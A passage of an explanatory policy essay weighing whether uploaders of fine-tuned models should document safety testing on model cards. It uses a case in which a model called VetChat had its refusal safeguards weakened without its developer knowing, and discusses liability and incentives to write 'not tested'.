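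How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. It would be weak against deliberate misuse, because people who intend harm have the strongest reasons to avoid the rule. But the clinics' problem with VetChat comes from a developer who meant no harm and didn't know that the safeguards had weakened. That developer has no reason to switch hubs to avoid a question about refusals, and might test the model after being asked. No study has measured how much harm comes from such accidents and how much from deliberate misuse, so the two sides may disagree partly because they have different users in mind.

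Supporters also argue that documentation would make responsibility clearer. Hugging Face's terms already make the uploader responsible, but without a model card, a clinic that relied on VetChat would find it hard to show what the developer had promised. If the card falsely stated that the developer had tested the model's refusals, the clinic could cite that statement in a complaint. The clinic would also know that it had to test the refusals itself if the developer had honestly written "not tested" on the card.

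Hobbyists might write as little as possible, since every claim could be held against them. Chae and colleagues think clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty, particularly for researchers, if the rules explicitly protected people who follow them. Without that protection, even a developer who had run a test and disliked the result could find it safest to write "not tested".
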